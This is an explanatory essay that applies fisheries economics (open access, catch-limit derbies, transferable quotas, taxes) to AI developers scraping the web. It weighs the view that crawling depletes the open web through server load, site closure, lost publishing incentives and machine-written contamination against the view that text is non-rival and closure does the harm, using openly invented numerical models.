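# AI training data as an open-access resource: do scraping races deplete the web, and could property rights or quotas slow them?

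## How open-access fishing works, and how web data is collected

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train their models largely on text, images and code copied from the public web, where anyone can read or collect a page. Economists have argued since the 1950s that when fishing waters are open to everyone, too many boats go out, the stock shrinks, and the fleet as a whole earns only enough to cover its costs. How much of that analysis holds for web data, and could property rights or quotas, which fisheries have tried, slow its collection?

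Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can practically keep people from using it. Bread is both. Fish in the open sea are rival, because a fish caught by one boat is gone for the next, but nobody can easily keep other boats away. A text is non-rival because any number of people can copy it without using it up. It is excludable if its publisher puts it behind a login or paywall, but not if it is on an open page. The theory of overfishing concerns goods that are rival and open to everyone, so much of the argument about web data depends on whether anything involved is rival. Web servers are slightly rival, because each automated visit uses capacity that the site's owner pays for. People's willingness to keep publishing openly may be rival too, but that is harder to settle.

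A resource is open access when anyone may take from it and no one can exclude others. Older writing often calls this "common property", which has caused confusion. A village that shares a pasture under its own rules and keeps strangers off it has common property, but the pasture is not open access. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (1975), complained that modern economists had misunderstood common-property institutions, which had been useful in managing resources since prehistory. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin called the overuse of open-access resources the tragedy of the commons. As Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, William Lloyd had described the same problem in lectures in the 1830s, and the modern theory is usually credited to two economists, Gordon in 1954 and Scott in 1955.

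### Boats enter until the profit is gone

In 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. He found that catches in several fisheries, especially lobster, had not grown for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. The fishermen were poor, and there were too many of them. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his path from that survey to the article that founded the field, *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954). In it, Gordon argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation happens because "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income that a resource yields above the cost of harvesting it. Good farmland yields rent because its owner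 can keep other farmers off and charge for its use. Nobody can do that with the open sea, so any surplus draws in more boats until the surplus is gone.

Textbooks present the argument as the Gordon-Schaefer model, after Gordon and the American biologist Milner Schaefer. *Fisheries bioeconomics* (Seijo, Defeo and Salas, 1998), a manual from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), builds the model in three steps.

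A fish stock of X tonnes grows each year by rX(1 − X/K), where K is the largest stock the waters can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is fastest at half of K, because a small stock has few fish to breed and a full one has no room to grow. Boats catch qEX tonnes a season, where E is the number of boats and q is the fraction of the stock that each boat takes. The stock holds steady when the catch equals the growth. If a tonne of fish sells for p and a boat's season costs c, each boat makes pqX − c. Boats join while that figure is positive and leave when it is negative, so the fleet settles where revenue equals cost. The cost includes what the skipper's labour and capital could have earned elsewhere, so a fleet that earns no rent still makes an ordinary living.

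As an invented example, let K be 1,000 tonnes, r be 0.4 and q be 0.01, so that each boat catches one percent of the stock in a season. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a boat costs $2,000 a season. A boat earns $10 for every tonne of fish in the sea, so it breaks even when the stock is down to 200 tonnes. The stock then grows by 0.4 × 200 × 0.8, or 64 tonnes a year, and each boat lands 2 tonnes. So 32 boats go out and land 64 tonnes, which sell for $64,000 and cost $64,000 to catch.

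A single owner of the fishery would instead run 16 boats, the number that gives the highest rent. With E boats, the stock settles at 1,000 − 25E tonnes, so the yearly catch is 10E − 0.25E² tonnes and the rent is 8,000E − 250E² dollars.

| Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Fleet's costs | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 64 | 8 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
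| 16 | 600 | 96 | 6 | $32,000 | $64,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 100 | 5 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 32 | 200 | 64 | 2 | $64,000 | $0 |

Eight boats land as much as 32 do. The largest catch that the stock can sustain, 100 tonnes, takes 20 boats. An owner maximising rent would use only 16, because the last four add 4 tonnes of fish and $8,000 of cost. The open-access fleet of 32 is exactly twice that size, and Seijo and colleagues show that this ratio holds for any values of the constants in the model.

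Individual skippers still have a reason to join once the fleet reaches 16 boats. Suppose a seventeenth does. Once the stock has adjusted, the new boat lands 5.75 tonnes and its owner clears $3,750 after costs. But the fleet's total catch rises by only 1.75 tonnes, because the first 16 boats each catch a quarter of a tonne less. The new boat has added $1,750 worth of fish at a cost of $2,000. A skipper who stayed in port to avoid this would leave the place to someone else. The thirty-second boat lands 2 tonnes and cuts the fleet's total catch by almost 6.

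Anything that makes fishing more profitable makes the result worse. If the price of fish doubles or the cost of a boat halves, the break-even stock falls from 200 tonnes to 100 and the yearly catch from 64 tonnes to 36. Gear that doubles the share of the stock each boat catches has the same effect.

These are equilibria, and a fishery can overshoot before it reaches one. Seijo and colleagues simulate a fishery with a rent-maximising fleet of 289 vessels and an open-access fleet of 578, where boats enter in proportion to current profits. The fleet grows past 630 vessels before yields and net revenues drop, and it takes 50 years to settle. The model also assumes constant prices, unchanging technology and a stock that responds at once to fishing, none of which quite holds in real fisheries. Its prediction that boats give up before they have caught the last fish fails if the species cannot survive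 at the break-even stock.

The model's history matters for applying it beyond fish. Seijo and colleagues, like most textbooks, describe Gordon as adding economics to Schaefer's biology. Parent and colleagues, who read both men's letters, found that Gordon did not know Schaefer's work when he wrote his 1954 article. That article had no growth curve. It assumed that the fish population falls in a straight line as the catch rises, so the catch keeps rising with effort, but ever more slowly. Schaefer read the article and combined the two models in 1957. In an earlier version, from 1953, Gordon had held the fish population fixed and relied on diminishing returns, with each boat bringing in less as more boats fish the same grounds, and the rent disappears in that version too.

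So harvesters can waste a resource's whole surplus without depleting it if each newcomer earns mainly by taking from the others. On the web, a shrinking stock and wasteful competition have to be looked for separately, because evidence of one does not establish the other.

### A catch limit starts a race

The obvious remedy for overfishing is a total allowable catch, a limit on what the whole fleet may take in a year. Scientists estimate the stock, the regulator sets a safe limit, and the fishery closes when the fleet reaches it. If boats have no individual shares of that limit, they race to catch as much as they can before the fishery closes, which is known as a derby.

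Homans and Wilen (1997), in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use*, worked out where such a race ends. Their regulator chooses a target catch to keep the stock safe, then sets the season length according to how much the fleet can catch. Given that season length, boats enter until the rent is gone. Fleet size, season length, catch and stock reach equilibrium together. They quantified the model with data from the North Pacific halibut fishery, which had a long record of regulation. Homans's thesis on the same model, *Modeling regulated open access resource use*, also added a market for the fish.

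Suppose the regulator of the invented fishery sets the limit at 96 tonnes, the catch that the single owner would have chosen. With the stock at 600 tonnes, a boat lands 0.06 tonnes a day, so 16 boats need 100 days to reach the limit. Each lands 6 tonnes and makes a profit of $4,000, which attracts more boats. With 32 boats, the season lasts 50 days, and each boat lands 3 tonnes and still makes $1,000. Entry stops at 48 boats, when the season lasts 33 days and each boat lands 2 tonnes, because the $2,000 it earns only covers the $2,000 it spends.

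The stock is safe at 600 tonnes, and consumers get 96 tonnes of fish a year, up from 64 under open access. But the catch limit has not improved the fleet's finances. Landing the 96 tonnes now costs $96,000, when 16 boats could have done it for $32,000. The $64,000 difference is the rent, which is spent on 32 unneeded boats. Colin Clark (1980), in *Towards a Predictive Model for the Economic Regulation of Commercial Fisheries*, used a model of individual vessels to reach the same general result, that a total catch quota does not improve the economic performance of an open-access fishery.

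This result assumes that a boat costs $2,000 however few days it fishes. If the whole cost were fuel and daily wages, 48 boats working 33 days would cost no more than 16 boats working 100, and crowding would waste nothing. A derby is expensive to the extent that each boat must spend a fixed amount up front to take part. The same is true of other races, including any among AI developers, so estimating the waste would require knowing how much each competitor spends just to take part.

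Owners can waste the money on engines as well as on extra boats. If one owner in the 16-boat fleet buys an engine that doubles the daily catch, the season shortens from 100 days to 94, and that boat lands 11.3 tonnes instead of 6. The owner gains about $5,300 a year, all of it at the expense of the other 15. When they have all bought the same engine, the season lasts 50 days and each boat lands 6 tonnes again, but every owner has an engine to pay for. FAO's *Techniques for Regulating Fishing Mortality* describes this from experience: when a catch limit was not divided among vessels, they grew larger and more powerful, and the rush disrupted the seasonal pattern of the fishery. A closed season on its own has a similar weakness, because good catches in the open months attract more fishing capacity, which can raise pressure on the stock to its earlier level or higher.

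### What an individual quota changes

An individual transferable quota is a tradable right to a fixed share of the total allowable catch. Christy (1973), in *Fisherman quotas*, proposed an early version for domestic fisheries as "a tentative suggestion".

If each of the 16 owners gets a sixteenth of the limit, 6 tonnes, the faster engine brings its owner nothing, since the boat may land 6 tonnes whether it takes 50 days or 100. Nobody else can take those 6 tonnes in the meantime, so the owner can wait for good weather or a better price. The Congressional Research Service's *Individual Transferable Quotas in Fishery Management*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the same reasons for expecting a guaranteed share to slow or end the race. Evidence on fisheries reform is needed to tell whether real quota programmes did so.

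Trading matters when the fleet is already too large. Suppose the regulator hands out shares in the middle of the derby, 2 tonnes to each of the 48 boats. A boat that works the full 100 days can land 6 tonnes for the same $2,000, so its owner can lease the shares of two neighbours and sell another $4,000 worth of fish at no extra fishing cost. The neighbours were only breaking even, so they gain from almost any payment that lets them leave their boats in port. Trading continues until 16 boats remain and the fishery's $64,000 profit is restored.

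People who want to fish bid up the price of leasing shares to about $667 a tonne, where a boat leasing 6 tonnes just covers its costs. The rent therefore goes to whoever held the shares at the start, who may not be the people who fish. Countries dividing a catch among foreign fleets have often based the division on who had fished there before. The same rule for individuals rewards those who caught the most under open access. The FAO chapter calls such an allocation an effective property right, and says governments should therefore weigh it against the rest of their fisheries policy.

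A tax can have the same effect. With a tax of $667 on each tonne landed, open-access entry stops at 16 boats, the stock stays at 600 tonnes, and the $64,000 goes to the treasury. Clark found that taxes and transferable catch quotas are equally efficient in theory, so the choice between them is largely about who receives the money. Licences that only limit the number of boats are less effective, because owners still gain from fitting bigger engines. In Clark's model, fishermen distort their spending unless the regulator controls every input.

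Both quotas and taxes depend on counting. Somebody has to estimate the stock to set the limit, and then know what each boat lands. The FAO chapter reports that catch limits often made the data worse, because fishermen under-reported, and that several groups of scientists had said they could not calculate a limit. Fishermen also threw back less valuable fish to fill their quotas with the best. Policing the high seas is extremely expensive where it is possible at all, and the chapter suggests checking the fish at the first sale and treating a buyer of illegal catch much like a receiver of stolen goods. A quota on web crawling would also need a unit to count and a place to count it.

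Users can also manage a shared resource themselves, without private shares or a government limit. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users excluded outsiders and made and policed their own rules.

### How developers collect web data

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It starts from a list of addresses, requests each page, saves a copy and adds the page's links to the list. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s. Collecting content this way is called scraping. It most easily reaches the open web, the pages that anyone can read without a login or payment.

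Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, usually with robots.txt, a small text file at the root of a website that lists which programs may fetch which pages. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, formally adopted it in 2022 and warned that its rules do not control access. To turn away GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text, a site needs two lines, one that names the program and one that disallows every page. A crawler can still fetch the pages if its operator ignores the file. To prevent that, an owner has to block the crawler's network addresses, require a login or charge for access. All of these measures, including robots.txt, are forms of closure, meaning that they withdraw content from crawlers. Logins and paywalls also turn away human readers.

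Many developers can get a site's text without visiting it. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, crawls the web and publishes the results as free snapshots, each holding billions of pages. OpenAI gave filtered Common Crawl text a 60 percent weight in the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built a collection of about 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from 96 of the snapshots. Such projects strip out the page code, discard spam and duplicates, and keep the text that looks useful. Fishing has no equivalent of these snapshots, which a hundred laboratories can use after websites have served each page only once. When every developer runs its own crawler, the same site has to serve the same pages many times.

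Developers use web pages for training or for grounding. In training, a developer runs the text through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model is then finished, for now, and answers questions without going back to the pages. Grounding happens when somebody asks a question. The system searches the web, fetches a few relevant pages and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with links. One good copy of an old page can be enough for training, but grounding requires the current version, which the system may fetch again for the next user, so the traffic grows with the number of questions. Some developers use separate programs for the two purposes, and OpenAI lets a site refuse GPTBot, its training crawler, while still admitting its search crawler.

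A refusal that a site adds to robots.txt today applies only to later visits, not to text already in a developer's storage or in Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008. A fishing fleet has to go out every year because people eat the catch, but a developer that copied the web in 2020 can train many models on that copy and needs to return only for new or changed pages. Blocking crawlers therefore hurts a newcomer without an archive more than it hurts a firm that began early.

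Crawlers do not use up existing pages, so if the comparison with fishing holds at all, the stock is the supply of new pages, which depends on people continuing to write and to leave their writing open. Writers on AI data have mostly borrowed the general idea of a commons. Applying calculations about fishing derbies and quotas to the supply of new pages is an extrapolation, and it needs evidence that crawling reduces that supply as fishing reduces fish stocks.

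## The view that scraping uses up the open web

People who think that scraping depletes the web worry that it will leave less new writing openly available. Developers take text without paying for it, then sell products that many people use instead of visiting the sites it came from. The sites lose readers and income, so their owners write less or put their work behind a login. Eventually, on this view, developers run short of the open text that their models need.

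### Who makes the argument

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar put forward an early version of this view in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They define the digital commons as humanity's collective intellectual and cultural work in digital form, including Wikipedia, Reddit, online news and scientific papers. Writers and site owners bear the cost of producing this work, while developers charge for models trained on it, and Chan and colleagues call part of that income rent. In Gordon's fishery, boats keep arriving until the rent is gone, but Chan and colleagues think AI developers keep theirs because few others can make use of so much text. They also warn that the commons could decay if its contributors get no support or resent what they see as theft. They propose a public trust to control the data.

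Huang and Siddarth's *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) describes commons as resources that are rival and non-excludable, and that individuals may therefore free-ride on or poison. Text does not fit this definition because it is non-rival. The idea of poisoning is still useful, since people can spoil a shared collection by adding bad material as well as by removing good material.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) made the strongest form of the claim that scraping uses up the open web at the end of *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, which tested whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books. They took paragraphs from 34 books published by O'Reilly Media, had another company's model write three paraphrases of each, and asked OpenAI's models to pick out the original. If a model does this better for books published before its training data ends than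 for later ones, it has probably seen the earlier books. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82 at separating the earlier books from the later ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the test covered only 24 books, five of them from after the cutoff.

From there Rosenblat and colleagues argue that developers who do not pay creators "risk depleting the very resources upon which their AI systems depend". They call this a tragedy of the commons and expect a downward spiral in the quality and diversity of what is online. Their experiment provides evidence about what OpenAI trained on, but it did not measure whether anyone wrote less as a result, and its main finding concerns paywalled text, not pages on the open web. The depletion argument comes from an earlier article by Tim O'Reilly, a co-author of the study and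 chief executive of the company that published the books.

Others use the same phrase for a complaint about consent. You On AI's *The Tragedy of the AI Data Commons*, an entry in an online field guide, describes a working paper of that name that Max Fang wrote at Stanford in February 2025. Fang starts from Ostrom's work on how users govern shared resources. Millions of people contributed text under rules meant for human readers, such as the norms of the open internet and the terms of social platforms. AI developers then put that text to a new use without giving the contributors a say. This complaint would stand even if the web kept growing, and it bears on depletion only if contributors respond by withdrawing.

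Some people inside the industry agree with the critics. *The largest theft of labor in human history* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a legal brief, made public in September 2026, in which The New York Times and other publishers quote internal Microsoft documents. One document says the company's AI content strategy "has started a 'doom loop'" that will damage both its own models and the web. Another passage reads "LLMs are a product that destroys its supply chain", according to *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (AV Club, 2026). *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports similar private warnings at OpenAI. However, the publishers chose these passages to win a lawsuit, and the staff were writing mainly about AI answers that replace visits to news sites rather than about crawling.

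### Four ways scraping could shrink the supply

Scraping could reduce the supply of good open pages by overloading the servers that host them, provoking owners to close them, taking away reasons to publish, or leading to a web full of machine-written text.

Scraping can put a heavy load on the sites that host content. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads from Wikipedia and its sister projects rose 50 percent from January 2024, and that scrapers accounted for 65 percent of the traffic that used the most resources. Small donations from readers have traditionally paid for those servers, so donors ended up subsidising the training of commercial models. Wikipedia is famous enough that its foundation can bargain, and it now sells access to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others, but small archives have less leverage. Invest in Open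 Infrastructure, which supports open research services, warns that heavy bot traffic threatens to push some small collections offline, cutting off human readers too.

Server capacity is rival, meaning that one scraper's use leaves less for others, so this part of the argument is closest to fishing. But the load depends more on how developers collect text than on how much they end up with. Khattar and Kostakis complain that firms scraped Wikipedia aggressively instead of using the interfaces it already offers for automated access.

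Site owners who no longer want to pay for these visits, or who object to the use of their work, can refuse crawlers. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) lists the methods, which include robots.txt refusals, restrictive terms of service and commercial blocking services, and warns that they may gradually close the open web. These methods are imprecise. A robots.txt file lists crawlers by name, and a crawler's name does not reliably indicate what its operator will do with the text. An owner who only wants to stop commercial training may therefore turn away all crawlers, including those run by academic and other non-commercial projects.

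People publish for money, for reputation or because they like helping, and they usually need readers for any of these. Chan and colleagues expected that people who got immediate answers from a language model would stop visiting web pages, which would cut the advertising income of sites such as Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They also expected fewer contributions to volunteer forums like Reddit's r/AskHistorians.

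Vincent and Pham's *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* traces the worry about losing volunteers to before chatbots, around 2015, when Google was showing Wikipedia's text in answer boxes without attribution. Readers who got their answer from the box had no need to visit Wikipedia, which finds its editors and donors among its visitors. Researchers called this the paradox of reuse. Google could fix it fairly easily by adding links. The first chatbots brought the problem back because they had no links, though many now search the web and cite what they find. Vincent and Pham distinguish two ways AI products can take readers away from a site. The products compete for people's attention, as any new pastime does, and they answer questions with a site's own content without crediting it, but only the second requires scraping.

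Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that if an AI firm can freely take people's work and make a substitute from it, people have little incentive to invest in good work. This is the free-rider problem that copyright is supposed to solve. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports the same view, that creative work will "dry up from underinvestment", described as a classic tragedy of the commons. That label is loose, because Hardin's pasture fails when too many animals eat the grass, whereas here too few people produce something that any number could use. A limit on copying might cure overuse, but it would not pay anyone to write.

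Contamination can happen even if nobody stops writing, because machine-written text goes online beside human work and later models train on the mixture. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) repeats the common concern that this can degrade later models, an effect known as model collapse. Dai and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result, which they call the curse of precision. The better a model is, the more people rely on it when creating things, so their work becomes more alike and the next model learns less from it. In their mathematical model, this can happen even if the developer keeps acquiring fresh work from people. The result is theoretical and depends on AI assistance making people's work more uniform.

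Machine-written text also uses up the time of the people who screen contributions to shared projects. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, writes that open-source projects, Wikipedia and academic journals all rely on people to check contributions and reject the bad ones. These people now face a flood of poor submissions, and Williams thinks the effect on their motivation is dire. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with a language model's help. Williams accepts that AI also adds valuable things to the commons, including new mathematics.

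Contamination is more like pollution than fishing. It comes from people using models, so a developer that trained only on licensed text would contribute to it just as much.

### A model of the open stock

The fisheries model below is an invented illustration. It borrows from the Gordon-Schaefer model the idea that a stock settles where additions equal losses. None of these writers uses a fisheries model.

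Let S be the number of open pages, and let a be the number of new ones that people would publish each year if nobody crawled. A fraction d of existing pages disappears every year in any case, as sites shut down. E is the total amount of crawling by all developers. Each unit of crawling reduces new publishing by a fraction b and leads owners to close an extra fraction g of the open pages each year. The yearly change in the stock is then

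a(1 − bE) − (d + gE)S

and the stock settles where this is zero, at

S = a(1 − bE) / (d + gE).

The parameter b accounts for people losing reasons to publish, and g accounts for closure and for server load that leads hosts to go offline or block crawlers. Suppose a is 100 million pages, d is 0.1, b is 0.02 and g is 0.01.

| Total crawling (E) | New pages a year (millions) | Share of open pages lost each year | Open stock (millions) |
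|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 90 | 15% | 600 |
| 10 | 80 | 20% | 400 |
| 20 | 60 | 30% | 200 |

At a crawling level of E = 10, people publish a fifth less than they would without crawling, but the open stock is 60 percent smaller, mostly because of closure. The stock would settle at 500 million if crawling caused closure without affecting publishing, and at 800 million if it discouraged publishing without causing closure. After crawling rises from zero to 10, the stock takes about three and a half years to get halfway to its new level. If crawling then stopped but owners kept their closed pages closed, getting halfway back would take about seven years, because only new publishing would refill the stock.

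These numbers are made up. The real values of b and g could be much smaller, or zero, and the only way to find out is to measure closure and publishing.

The model doesn't distinguish human-written pages from machine-written ones, so it has to be extended to cover contamination. Suppose that people also put 50 million machine-written pages online each year, that a tenth of all such pages disappear each year, and that their owners never block crawlers because the pages cost almost nothing to make. The web then holds a steady 500 million of them. Human-written pages make up two-thirds of the open web when nobody crawls, 44 percent at E = 10 and 29 percent at E = 20. Closure raises the machine-written share even though nobody is generating more text than before.

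Now suppose that ten developers each do one of the 10 units of crawling. If one of them stayed out, the stock would be 432 million pages instead of 400 million, so its crawling reduces the stock available to each of the ten, itself included, by about 32 million pages. The developer therefore bears a tenth of the loss it causes. If fresher copies are worth as much to it as 100 million open pages, it will crawl, although the ten together lose the equivalent of 316 million. A single firm that did all the crawling would take the whole loss into account.

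A developer that ignores how its scraping affects other developers is like a skipper who joins a crowded fishing fleet and ignores the smaller catches of the other boats. Boats divide a smaller stock of fish, but when a page closes to scrapers, every developer loses it. Each additional developer that relies on the open web therefore adds to the total harm from a closed page, without giving any other developer more reason to scrape less.

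A tenth is probably too high a share for an established developer. Other people lose pages too, including readers who meet a new paywall and researchers whose crawlers a site now blocks. The developer also still has its copies of closed pages, so it loses only the updates and whatever people would have gone on to write.

### Expected closure as a reason to hurry

In a fishing derby, boats hurry because the season ends when the fleet reaches the catch limit. The web has no such limit, but developers have a reason to crawl sooner because any site may close to crawlers, and they keep what they copied before then.

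Suppose a copy of a site is worth $100 to a developer. Copying the site this year instead of next year costs an extra $10, because the developer will have to come back for the changes, but the site may close before next year. If the chance of closure is 5 percent, waiting loses $5 on average and saves $10, so the developer waits. If the chance is 20 percent, waiting loses $20 on average, so the developer crawls now.

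If crawling itself prompts sites to close, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose ten developers could crawl a site, and its chance of closing within the year is 2 percent, plus 2 percentage points for every other developer that crawls it now. A developer that expects the other nine to wait sees a 2 percent risk and waits too, but if it expects them all to crawl, it sees a 20 percent risk and crawls. If it expects four others to crawl, the risk is 10 percent and the two choices are equally good. All ten could therefore wait for the year or all crawl now, and either way each would be acting sensibly given what the others did. The site is about ten times as likely to close if they all crawl as if they all wait.

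The example resembles a bank run more than a fishing derby. Under a shared catch limit, a skipper gains from a faster engine whatever the others do. Here, a developer gains from hurrying only if it expects enough others to hurry, or expects the site to close for some other reason. Reports that many sites are about to block crawlers could start a rush even if nobody had been planning one, and a site could prevent a rush by promising to stay open, if developers believed it.

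*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, gives a different reason for haste. It argues that models break down when they train on AI-generated data, so firms have an incentive to take as much human-made data as they can "as quickly as possible" to stay ahead of their competitors. Contamination makes human text more valuable, but firms need to hurry only if they expect that text to become harder to get or harder to tell apart from machine-written text. For text from before chatbots, Common Crawl's free archive removes much of that urgency, because developers can download the old snapshots whenever they like.

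Stockpiling also helps only with training. A developer whose model uses current pages to answer questions cannot prepare for a news site blocking scrapers by copying the site today, because the copy will not include later news.

### Where the comparison with fish fails

Text is non-rival, so any number of developers can copy the same page. Even Williams, who calls the AI industry's use of the commons a kind of theft, grants that in a limited view it leaves the existing commons "untouched". Developers therefore have no fixed total to divide, and one that arrives late at an open site can still copy everything on it.

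This means developers can do less damage without collecting less data, whereas a fishing fleet has to land less fish, at least for a while, to spare the stock. If developers shared one crawl, as Common Crawl's users do, E would fall in the illustrative model without any of them losing a page. Load can therefore fall a long way without any limit on what developers may use. Closure would also fall where owners object to the traffic, but an owner who objects to the training itself would still have a reason to refuse.

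Closing a page also differs from killing a fish because the page still exists, and its owner can reopen it or sell access to it. The stock could therefore recover much faster than in the model if owners changed their minds.

An overfished stock grows slowly because new fish come from existing fish. In the model, by contrast, people publish the same number of new pages however many are already online. That assumption may be wrong for sites that depend on volunteers. Vincent and Pham describe traffic as regenerating Wikipedia's volunteer energy, as readers become editors and their articles bring in more readers. If that cycle weakened enough, a site might not recover even after the crawlers had left, like a fish species with too few breeders.

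The weakest part of the comparison is the link between crawling and lost reasons to publish. A developer could stop crawling, keep answering questions from the text it already holds, and draw readers away from websites almost as before. Much of b would then come from answering questions, and a limit on crawling would not reduce it. With the invented numbers, if all crawling stopped at E = 10 but the answers kept affecting publishing as before, the stock would return to 800 million pages rather than 1,000 million.

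Models keep getting better while the sites they learned from lose visitors, which Vincent and Pham raise as a further difficulty for the depletion view. They suggest that people's contributions are moving instead of disappearing. Somebody who would once have asked about a bug on a public forum now fixes it with an AI coding assistant, and the company that runs the assistant gets the record of how they did it. The company can train on that record, and its customers benefit from the better model for as long as it keeps prices low. Vincent and Pham call this a quasi-enclosure, because the company could raise its prices or end the service at any time.

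If they are right, the open web can shrink without developers running out of data. Firms with many users would then have little selfish reason to protect it, and the loss would fall on the public and on new firms that have no users to learn from.

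## The view that copying uses nothing up and closure does the harm

People who reject the depletion view point out that text is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves it intact for others. They argue that the more developers use a text, the better, and that the loss comes from shutting developers out.

### What wide use is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2020) turned this argument into an economic model in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They compare data with factory equipment, such as the buildings and forklifts that each car maker needs for itself. If that equipment were non-rival, every car worker could use the whole industry's stock at the same time, and output would rise sharply.

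In the simplest version of the model, a firm's output per worker is D^η, where D is its data and η measures how much data matters. Customers generate one piece of data with every unit they buy. Suppose there are ten equal firms, and a firm's own data and the industry's pooled data each get a weight of one half. Suppose also that η is 0.1, so that doubling the data raises output by about 7 percent. A firm that can use only its own data has 0.5 units of effective data for each unit it sells. If all ten share, it has 5.5, because it adds half of the ten units the industry generates. The extra output generates more data, and each firm ends up producing about 30 percent more with the same workers.

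Firms may refuse to share data because they fear a rival will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that detects skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital network keeps its images to itself, every program learns from only a fraction of the cases. They also warn that if a government sharply limits the use of data to protect privacy, the losses could exceed the gains.

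People who think scraping depletes the web can accept all of this for data that already exists. But the model treats data as a by-product, like the driving records a car generates whether or not anybody pays for them. Encyclopedia articles are different because people write them deliberately. Jones and Tonetti allow that there may be incentive reasons not to let every firm use all data. In their simulations, outcomes come close to the best possible when consumers own their data and sell it to every interested firm, rather than when firms take it for free.

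Copying a site's text doesn't use it up, but readers are rival, so the site can still lose them to a chatbot. Botero Arcila has argued for governing data more like a commons, and in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes a further premise of that position, that people can share data widely without polluting it. Contamination by machine-written text puts that premise in doubt.

In its pure form, the non-rivalry view sets b and g, the effects of crawling on publishing and on closure in the previous section's stock model, to zero. The open stock is then a/d, or 1,000 million pages with the invented numbers, however much anyone crawls. Few people would defend a g of exactly zero, since some owners do block crawlers. It is more defensible to say that g measures owners' decisions, which they could make differently, rather than damage done by copying. A new login page locks readers out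 either way. The two sides can therefore agree on how many pages have closed and still disagree about whether to restrain crawling or closure.

### Whether AI can make volunteers contribute more

The other effect, b, could even be negative, meaning AI leads people to contribute more. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, concludes that it probably won't. He models a site like Stack Overflow, where volunteers answer programmers' questions in return for badges and a reputation score.

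A user posts a question, and one randomly chosen contributor sees it. Answering takes effort and brings a personal reward, such as reputation. Every contributor also benefits a little from an answer, whoever writes it. The contributor who sees the question can therefore free ride by doing nothing and hoping the next person will answer.

If an AI trained on the site's old answers handles the easy questions instantly and for free, and users post only the harder ones as a result, the next person to see a question is less likely to find it worth answering. Contributors then gain less by waiting for someone else to answer, so they take on some questions they would previously have left to others.

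Suppose, as an invented example, that a contributor gains $10 when a question gets an answer, or 10 percent less for each round of delay. The reputation reward cancels the effort that a question demands of everyone, and each contributor's remaining cost is equally likely to be anything up to $20. Without AI, Gans's equations give a cut-off of $3.73, and contributors answer only if their cost is below it. A contributor at the cut-off gains $6.27 by answering and expects the same from waiting. If AI takes over every question that costs less than $2 and the other contributors behave as before, waiting is worth only $4.38. Contributors therefore become more willing to answer, and the cut-off settles at $4.60.

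However, the chance that any one contributor answers falls from 19 percent to 13 percent. This drop follows from the model itself, in which contributors accept harder questions only because the next person has become less likely to answer. When Gans writes that the set of training data expands, he is counting the easy answers that the AI now supplies. The gain for future training comes from the harder questions, between $3.73 and $4.60 in the example, which people previously left for somebody else.

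That makes the fall in activity on Stack Overflow harder to interpret. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* cites research that found activity had dropped by 25 percent relative to comparable sites in Russia and China six months after ChatGPT's release, and treats this as a sign of undersupply. Gans would also expect fewer human answers, so a fall in the number of difficult questions that people answer would be better evidence against him.

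Gans's result depends on the AI being free, immediate and as good as a contributor. He thinks it still holds if these conditions are slightly relaxed, because a user who gets a poor answer can still post the question. But the user has to recognise that the answer is poor. A programmer can run the code, whereas someone asking about history or medicine often has no such test.

Gans also assumes that the personal reward for answering stays constant. He accepts that it could fall if there were fewer users to award reputation points, or if contributors disliked giving free training data to commercial firms. A large enough fall, he accepts, would reverse his conclusion. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) found little research on how contributors respond to the explicit use of their work for commercial AI, so Gans had little evidence for setting the reward.

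The model considers one question at a time, so it leaves out the cost of running the site. Gans notes that a site funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it has to close, and AI firms might then need to support it. AI firms could also pay for individual answers, but he finds they would leave some worthwhile ones unpaid. A higher payment also encourages the next contributor to answer, which makes waiting more attractive again.

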